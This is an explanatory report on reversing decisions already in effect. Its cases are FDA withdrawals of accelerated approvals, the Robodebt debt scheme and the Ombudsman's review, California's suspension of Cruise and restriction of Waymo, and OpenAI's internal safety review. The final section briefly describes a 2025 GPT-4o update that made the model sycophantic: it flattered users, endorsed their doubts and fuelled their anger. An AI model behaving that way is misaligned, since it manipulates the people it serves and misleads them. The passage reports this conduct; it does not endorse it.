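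If a trial starts early, researchers can recruit patients before the drug goes on sale. FDA can also make part of its decision while it can still refuse approval without taking the drug away from patients. But an expert in a radio report carried by KMUW (2023) stressed that the new powers are mostly discretionary, so FDA doesn't have to use them.

The reform would have helped only partly with Makena. Its confirmatory trial was already under way in 2011, so that requirement would have changed little. The new procedure might have made the 30-month dispute much shorter, but not the 19 months FDA took to propose withdrawal. The law did not apply to cases already in progress.

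### The record through 2026

The maker of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first company to contest a withdrawal under the new law. FDA withdrew the drug's approval in February 2024, seven months after formally proposing to do so, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. But FDA had warned in July 2021 that patients taking Pepaxto in its confirmatory trial had a higher risk of death, so the drug stayed approved for about 31 months after the warning.

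The general rise in withdrawals is hard to attribute to the law. FDA's list shows eight cancer uses withdrawn before 2021, then 14 in 2021 and 2022, before the reform could have had any effect. Nine more followed in 2023 and 2024. In 2021, FDA's cancer centre began a programme to monitor accelerated approvals, and most makers gave up a use when FDA asked. Withdrawals then slowed. According to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026), the withdrawal of one use of the cancer drug Xpovio in April 2026 was the first in oncology since 2024.

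The scheme can work quickly when the maker cooperates, as it did with Zepzelca. The drug received accelerated approval in 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. On 12 June 2026 its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced that patients on Zepzelca alone had lived a median of 8.7 months, against 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. FDA withdrew approval for that use on 30 September, less than four months later (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). But Jazz had less to lose than Covis, because Zepzelca remained approved as a maintenance treatment for the same cancer, whereas Makena had no other use.

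FDA doesn't always take a drug off the market when it fails its confirmatory trial. Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, failed its trial, and in 2024 FDA's advisers found the evidence too weak for full approval. FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the maker to withdraw Ocaliva, and the maker agreed.

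FDA went further in the maker's favour with Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, against 1.9 points for patients on a placebo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. FDA granted full approval for patients who could walk, partly because families valued improvements on other measures, and allowed early use in patients who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, FDA demanded that the maker stop shipments. Patients and parents campaigned for access, and FDA let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

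FDA has also made exceptions, letting a confirmatory trial start after approval. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval, so it needed the approval first. FDA gave it until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. Requiring an earlier start might have kept the drug from patients altogether, but with so few patients, the company seems unlikely to finish a convincing trial.

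FDA can also refuse a drug before it is sold. In September 2026 it indicated that the evidence for a new lung cancer drug from Merck and Daiichi Sankyo would not support accelerated approval, and the companies dropped their application (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*). This took no approved treatment away from patients and required no hearing.

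The reform doesn't cover drugs that receive ordinary approval with a promise of further study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, which FDA approved in 2021 for rare autoimmune diseases despite objections from its own experts. FDA required a safety study of 300 patients, partly to look for liver damage, but the company had enrolled 21 by late 2025. Meanwhile, FDA has identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

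### What early access is worth

The best argument for accelerated approval is that people with fatal diseases can't wait for better evidence. A patient with a year to live may reasonably prefer a drug that might not work now to a proven one in three years. Early HIV drugs reached patients through accelerated approval, as did imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia.

A common measure of the benefit is the time between a drug's accelerated approval and its conversion to full approval. USC Schaeffer Center (2025) gives a median of 3.2 years and treats it as the time patients gained. This may overstate the gain, because a company that could not sell the drug early might have finished its trial sooner. The figure also leaves out drugs that failed.

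Counting years of life is more informative. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) compared the gains with the costs in Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over. The study estimated how many Medicare patients had used each drug between its accelerated approval and its withdrawal or conversion to regular approval, up to the end of 2020. It then used trial results to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on standard treatment.

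| Early use of 90 cancer approvals by Medicare patients | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patients | 178,708 |
| Years of life gained by the end of 2022 | 76,164 |
| Share of those years from three approvals | 68% |
| Patients treated for uses later withdrawn | 17% |
| Extra Medicare spending | $20.1 billion |
| Extra spending on uses later withdrawn | $2.9 billion |

On these figures, the scheme added far more years of life than it took away. It cost about $263,000 for each year of life, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts often treat as good value. The gains were very uneven. Of the 90 approvals, 41 brought no gain in survival, four shortened lives, and only ten added six months or more per patient. The model probably leaves out some benefits, since it counts the gain as zero where trials had not measured survival and doesn't include improvements in quality of life.

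Faster withdrawals alone would save only a small part of the extra spending, because the withdrawn uses account for only a seventh of it. Medicare spent much more, about $11.9 billion, on uses for which trials found no survival benefit. FDA had converted many of these to full approval. Of the 51 uses that FDA converted, 26 had no evidence of longer survival, because the confirmatory trials had often relied on another indirect measure.

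Faster confirmatory trials would lower the cost of each year of life gained. Naci and colleagues estimated that it would fall to about $179,000 if early access were limited to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. In breast cancer, drug uses stayed under accelerated approval for an average of 16 months if they lengthened survival and 36 months if they did not.

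## Robodebt: an ombudsman reviews an automated debt system already running

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government departments, reviewed the automated debt collection scheme now known as Robodebt. The Ombudsman's office depended on the departments behind the scheme to explain it and hand over their legal advice. The scheme continued after the office published its report, which ministers cited as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 a court declared that the scheme's method could not establish a debt.

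### How averaging produced debts

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme. Employers reported a total to the tax office, often for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two and asked the person to go online and explain any difference. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit. The system followed fixed rules written by officials and did not use machine learning.

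Suppose, with invented numbers and simplified benefit rules, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she owes nothing. The system calculates differently:

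- Average earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 50% of ($1,000 − $100) = $450
- Supposed debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850

A 10% "recovery fee" could bring the total to $6,435. The calculation would have been right for someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, acting Ombudsman Glenn (2017) described a real case much like this one. "Ms H" left a job in November 2010, moved house and claimed benefits, but tax records showed her working for the same business all year. The system raised a debt of $5,874.53 against her. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times, and a debt collector wrote to her before the department reduced the debt to zero.

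Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could require employers to give details. Under Robodebt, Human Services expected to review about 783,000 in 2016–17, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from six or seven years earlier.

### The warning in 2014

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later traced the scheme's history. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that Social Services had said the plan would need new legislation. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on it.

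The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging. It said no legislation was necessary and the government would calculate income as before. Cabinet approved it as part of a package the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

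Human Services ran trials in 2015 and released the online system to about 1,000 people in July 2016. From September it sent 20,000 notices a week, without having properly evaluated the trials. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

Complaints and news reports multiplied over Christmas, and on 11 January 2017 the Ombudsman's office opened an investigation on its own initiative. It had already asked Human Services which law allowed averaging.

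| Request in 2017 | Reply |
|---|---|
| To Human Services, January: legal basis and advice for the system | Advice about the process, but not about calculating income by averaging |
| To Social Services, 19 February: any legal advice on averaging, past or present | Only an advice written in January 2017 |
| To Social Services, 24 February: the earlier advice about legislation, and related documents | The 2014 and 2017 advices, with a misleading explanation |

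Social Services' lawyers thought that the request of 19 February covered the 2014 advice. One draft reply included the advice, but the department left it out of the version it sent. The 2017 advice accepted averaging as a "last resort" without citing any statute or court decision. Its author recalled a colleague telling her that the department needed a legal justification for averaging.

The office noticed that something was missing because Human Services had given it the February 2015 briefing, which mentioned the need for legislation. When it asked again, Social Services sent the 2014 advice and said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because the plan had always let people do so. A Social Services lawyer had told colleagues the day before that the department's position had changed, but that this "doesn't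 represent a change in the legal position".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman. She had left the 2014 advice out of the first reply and knowingly made misleading statements in the second. The commission applied the civil standard of proof and found too little admissible evidence to refer her for prosecution. It cleared four of the six people it investigated.

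### How the departments shaped the report

On 30 January, less than three weeks into the investigation, the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and invited comments. One official told colleagues that this was an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's office was short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", especially the sections on accuracy and fairness, because they believed the outline relied on incorrect press stories.

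Agencies often check drafts for factual mistakes, and some of the department's corrections may have been right. But according to The New Daily (2023), the draft questioned whether the scheme was lawful and the final version did not. The Royal Commission held Glenn responsible for leaving those questions out, though it noted that the report contained "a good deal of input" from Human Services.

Glenn published the report on 10 April 2017. He criticised letters that gave no number for the compliance helpline and did not make clear that the system might average a person's income. In eight recommendations, he called for clearer letters, more help with finding old payslips, better service for vulnerable people and a review of some recovery fees. He also recommended that Human Services evaluate the system before expanding it. Human Services accepted all eight. The changes were useful because people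 who understood the letters could enter their real earnings and avoid averaging.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". By that standard, the $5,850 debt in the example counts as accurate, because the department has only the annual total. Glenn acknowledged that incomplete information could affect the amount, and that Human Services had never modelled how many debts were too high. He suggested testing a sample.

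Glenn also concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation, but he did not ask whether the legislation let the department base a debt on averaging alone. That gap was easy to miss, and in 2026 the anti-corruption commission still summarized the report as finding the system consistent with legislative requirements. The commission also recorded that Human Services had paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements and resumed it after the report.

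### The report as a defence

Ministers and officials then relied on the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful and appropriate. They used it to answer criticism from journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism".

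In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the Ombudsman in a public lecture at a conference for not asking whether averaging complied with the law, and suggested that someone test the question in the Federal Court. A Human Services lawyer in the audience emailed colleagues a running account. Before the conference, a senior official had proposed calling the Ombudsman, whose office was also due to speak there, to say that "further negativity" would help nobody.

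The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, had already ruled against the method in individual cases. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt. A Human Services lawyer found no legal error in the decision and recommended against an appeal. By 19 April, officials were compiling a list of ten decisions that had, for various reasons, overturned debts from the online system. The manager responsible for appeals warned colleagues, "If we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct".

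Human Services corrected the individual cases but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked. The department could therefore cite a public report in the scheme's favour while the decisions against it remained unpublished.

The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it not to mention the issue in its next report. That report, released on 3 April (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019), found "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations. By then, government lawyers had advised Human Services that averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court. An outside law firm had reached a similar conclusion in August 2018, but its advice remained a draft.

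### The courts and the cost

The Federal Court case concerned a recipient named Masterton. Human Services recalculated her debt at zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the department also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same periods.

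A second recipient, Amato, had also sued. The government settled that case in November 2019, and the settlement included the court's declaration against averaging. Shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged data alone. The announcement came just over 31 months after the Ombudsman's 2017 report.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts totalling $1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for $112 million, but lawyers reopened the claim after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million. This settlement includes $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average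 of $3,800 each.

Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the litigation funder has appealed over its own payout. In September, Parliament passed a law to facilitate the settlement, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government had promised to exempt the compensation from tax and benefit income tests. Money cannot repair all of the harm, since some recipients went hungry or died by suicide.

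### Concealment, timing and the Ombudsman's choice

Glenn told the Royal Commission that the departments had withheld important documents but that he had still doubted their legal advice. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that he admitted he should have referred the matter to the tribunal. An ombudsman can advise a department but cannot order it to stop, yet the office also left some of its powers unused. It could have demanded the documents by formal notice, and a Social Services lawyer had pointed out to colleagues that such a notice would leave few grounds for refusing.

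An earlier review would not have solved the problem of concealment. Cabinet considered the plan before launch and approved it without learning about income averaging or the legal warning. An ombudsman reviewing it in 2015 would have depended on the same officials for information.

Concealment does not fully explain the 2017 report either. When the office published it, it had held the 2014 advice and the briefing about legislation for forty days. The explanation that came with them was false, but Glenn could have written that the legal question remained open. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have kept the draft passage on lawfulness.

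If Robodebt had needed the Ombudsman's approval before launch, an unanswered legal question could have prevented it from starting. But the scheme was already running in April 2017, so it continued with the question unanswered, and its defenders treated the Ombudsman's silence on the question as approval. The late review also gave Social Services a reason to obtain legal advice supporting what Human Services was already doing. But it gave the Ombudsman's office cases like Ms H's, which showed the flaw in averaging more vividly than a legal memo could.

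The consequences of stopping the scheme were probably not what kept it running. No recipient depended on receiving a debt notice, the online system was reportedly on pause, and staff could have returned to checking the most suspicious cases by hand. The government would have lost savings already counted in its budget, but some of those savings were money that people did not owe. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

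Published doubts might not have been enough, given how Human Services treated the tribunal's decisions. But they would have deprived ministers of their best defence and given recipients an argument to use in court.

### Reforms since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, five of them about the Ombudsman. Two of the five called for the law to require departments to use their best endeavours to help an investigation, and to give the Ombudsman a stronger power to obtain information. A bill described by the Parliament of Australia proposed both changes. The other three called for a department's lawyers to oversee its replies, for the Ombudsman to keep a log of communications with the department, and for the power of referral to carry over to the tribunal's successor. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations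 on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

The Royal Commission also called for publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on benefits. It suggested the government consider a body to audit automated decisions, and said departments should let independent experts examine the rules behind those decisions.

These measures could make concealment harder. A duty to assist might have got the Ombudsman the 2014 advice at the first request, and a log would record attempts to influence a draft. But none of the five recommendations about the Ombudsman requires the office to say in its report when it doubts that a system is lawful.

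## Driverless cars in California: permits that can be suspended

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a driverless car company's permit the same day if the company misrepresents safety information, whereas the Commonwealth Ombudsman could only advise the departments that had withheld documents from his office. The DMV did this to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), in October 2023. In November 2026, it banned cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from freeways but not from city streets.

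### Two permits

A company needs permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers for money. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains that a company must hold the matching DMV permit first.

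| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Drivered testing | Pilot: passengers but no fares |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing | Pilot: passengers but no fares |
| Commercial service | Deployment | Deployment: fares allowed |

The California DMV revised its rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with ordinary-sized cars must test them for 50,000 miles at each stage before it applies for deployment. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles and the way the company runs them are safe.

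The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a new application whenever a company wants to add a type of road, enter a new area or raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The company usually has to drive another 25,000 test miles first. The DMV can therefore refuse an expansion before any passenger depends on it.

Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the cars keep running if the DMV does nothing. The DMV can suspend a permit on 30 days' notice if, for example, the company ignores a request for information or its cars pose an unreasonable risk. It can suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars have an open federal recall involving their driving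 system.

A company whose permit is suspended immediately can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. Its cars stay off the road in the meantime, and at the hearing the company has to show why the suspension should end. The drug Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale throughout its maker's dispute with the FDA.

### San Francisco's objections

By the summer of 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides at night in parts of San Francisco and give free ones at any hour. Cruise and Waymo asked the CPUC to let them charge around the clock. The city wanted the CPUC to set safety requirements first and then let the companies expand in steps (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023). A group of disability advocates supported Waymo, arguing that driverless cars were safer and more accessible than ordinary ride-hailing.

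The CPUC approved both requests three to one on 10 August 2023. San Francisco, which had no veto, filed motions to put the approvals on hold, claiming that it would otherwise "suffer serious harm", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

A week after the CPUC voted to expand the service, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the car's passenger was injured. Within nine days of the vote, the DMV had opened an investigation and told Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the investigation finished, as Hull (2023) reported. That halved the fleet of 100 by day and 300 by night that Cruise had described to the CPUC earlier in the month, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Because a company needs permits from both agencies, the DMV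 could act without asking the CPUC to reverse its vote.

### The collision and the video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

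Cruise met state officials the next day. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) stated that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the findings in early 2024. The firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. According to the firm, staff had played or tried to play the full video and planned to let it "speak for itself", but internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise then told the officials what they had missed. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive,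 and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). The fine concerned a written report to federal regulators, so it doesn't settle what happened with the video.

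The DMV did not have to settle the question of intent either before stopping the cars, and could leave it to others. It suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both misrepresentation and the cars' performance as grounds. The cars' performance would have justified the suspension even if Cruise had been completely open.

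### The end of Cruise

The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver. But within three days Cruise grounded its driverless cars across the country, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It later stopped supervised driving too. Its chief executive left, and in December so did nine others, including senior staff responsible for law, government relations and safety.

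GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into the company since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). GM blamed the time and money it would take to expand, and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed by letting rivals get ahead, but it came more than a year before GM's decision, and the DMV had told Cruise how to apply to get its permits back. GM's decision is an exception to the sunk-cost experiments, because GM abandoned an investment a thousand times larger than the one the students refused to abandon.

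### Waymo and the freeways

On 18 May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides, and the DMV imposed restrictions. In June Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company began returning to freeways in late July.

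On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the cars posed an imminent hazard because they kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles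 and other hazards.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel and continued its city-street service. At the end of November it issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

### Why the DMV could act

The DMV had itself issued the permits that it suspended or restricted, so its actions show that an agency can sometimes reverse its own decision. At Shoreham and Derrybrien, by contrast, the pressure to stop came from bodies that had not promoted the project. Reversal was easier for the DMV in 2023 because Cruise had only a few hundred cars in San Francisco and its passengers could still take a taxi, an ordinary ride-hailing car or a bus, so withdrawing the cars did little harm to anyone except Cruise and GM. Cruise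 also had a strong reason to cooperate, since its cars could earn nothing until it satisfied the DMV.

The DMV also had evidence. Under the 2026 rules, companies must send it crash reports and quarterly figures on miles driven and on cars that have become stuck. If the police issue a notice that a driverless car has broken a traffic law, the company must pass it on within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. This depends on companies reporting honestly. In both cases, though, outsiders supplied important evidence. Another agency told the DMV about the dragging, and a motorist filmed the Waymo car on Interstate 280. Outsiders can see driverless cars' mistakes more easily than Robodebt's, which were made in private letters.

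Waymo is harder to stop than Cruise was. By November 2025 it was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. The freeway ban shows that the DMV can still restrict a large company, but the DMV has not tried to suspend a whole service of that size, so it is unclear whether it could bear the consequences.

### Stopping part of a service

The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, roads, area, speed or operation in bad weather, or require it to put a person back in the car. These limits can take effect immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The DMV had already cut Cruise's fleet in 2023, but the new rules set out such limits as an alternative to suspending the permit.

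Suppose a company's freeway service brings little benefit and much of the danger. The amounts below are invented and cover the same future period.

| | City streets | Freeways | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of continuing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Withdrawal cost | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Expected harm needed to justify stopping | 190 | 20 | 210 |

A regulator that can only suspend the whole service will leave it running, because the expected harm of 50 is far below the 210 needed to justify stopping it. The freeway cars then keep running too, although their expected harm of 30 is above the 20 needed to justify stopping them. If the regulator can ban only the freeway cars, the result improves from 50 (100 − 50) to 60 (90 − 20 − 10). Partial restrictions help because they let the regulator avoid most of the withdrawal cost, not because they make it bolder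 or better informed.

Partial restrictions can also let a regulator avoid a decision it should make. If a fault in the driving software affects every road, banning the cars from one type of road may only hide it. In 2023 the DMV halved Cruise's fleet while it investigated, which made an accident less likely but didn't change how each car would react to one. The October collision happened less than seven weeks later.

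The rules also give local officials a small new power. In an emergency such as a fire, they can send a company an electronic message marking off an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. San Francisco still can't refuse a driverless taxi service.

### Federal recalls and Tesla's Autopilot

Federal law gives regulators no comparable permit to suspend. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, but it has to justify the order. The carmaker must then repair the car, replace it or refund the owner. Carmakers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one, and owners can generally keep driving until the repair.

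NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot shows how slowly an investigation can lead to a recall. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had crashed into vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Owners could keep using Autopilot, and the remedy was an over-the-air software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

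In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry, this time into whether the update had worked. The agency cited crashes in cars that already had the update, as well as its own test results. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation took 28 months to produce a recall, while the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. The comparison is a little unfair to NHTSA, which had to examine hundreds of crashes and deal with two million private owners. But the legal procedure explains more of the delay than the disruption of withdrawing Autopilot does. Tesla could have switched Autopilot off with a software update without taking away anyone's car, and every car already had a human driver.

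Waymo recalled its cars in June under federal law over its freeway problem and resumed freeway rides the next month. In November, its cars entered another construction zone. California now requires Waymo to show that its next fix works before the driverless cars return to freeways.

### Injuries caused by a suspension

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, taking them off the road also causes injuries. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. According to Fortune, the analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compares Waymo's cars with an estimate for comparable human drivers. Waymo produced the analysis itself. It is not a randomised experiment, so the result depends on how closely the estimate for human drivers matches the roads and conditions in which Waymo drives, and on how completely people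 report their crashes.

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a suspension replaced 10 million Waymo miles with human driving, there would be 40 injury crashes instead of about seven, or 33 more. Even if Waymo's cars were only 40% safer, there would be 16 more. The increase would be smaller because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. A regulator considering a full suspension should ask whether the fault would cause more harm than these extra crashes before the company could fix it.

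The 82% figure is less informative about freeways, because city streets probably account for most of the miles. Waymo's freeway service was suspended for part of the period and covered only some of its cities. An average over all crashes is also little guide to rare events such as a car driving into a road crew, which could kill several people at once. Waymo's record is therefore a much stronger argument against taking its cars off every road than against keeping them off freeways until Waymo can show they recognise construction zones.

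## OpenAI: internal safety review and products already in use

California's DMV has no financial interest in the driverless cars it regulates, but the people who review the safety of new models at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, either work for the company or sit on its board. They can see test results that outsiders can't, and they can hold a model back before any customer relies on it. But they depend on OpenAI's managers to tell them about a launch and give them time to examine it.

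OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, benefits all of humanity. To raise money, it later created a for-profit business and put the nonprofit's board in control of it.

### Two launches in 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint safety board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. According to Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without that board's approval, and nobody told OpenAI's directors. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had used an early version without the safety board's prior approval.

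OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She also accused Altman, the chief executive, of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She repeated the Twitter story in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial, quotes her as saying that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

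OpenAI's reply in 2024 dealt mainly with Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the directors did not fire Altman over product safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* adds that WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust and criticised the directors for acting "abruptly", without letting Altman respond. None of this contradicts Toner's account of how the board heard about ChatGPT.

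Managers may not have thought the launch important enough to bring to the board. OpenAI already sold access to similar models and presented ChatGPT as a free research preview. But ChatGPT had a million users within five days, so directors who wanted to question the launch would have been reviewing a product that was already popular.

### A week to test GPT-4o

By May 2024 OpenAI had a formal procedure for testing new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. On 13 May it launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could also talk and interpret images. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed these tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged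 that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI found no reason in the tests to stop the launch, and nobody has shown that longer testing would have revealed one. But a launch date fixed in advance makes it harder to act on a worrying result. Staff who found one in the last few days would have had little time to check whether they were right, and holding back the model would have meant canceling an announcement and a party.

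### The flattering update

Over the following year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. One of them, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update passed review.

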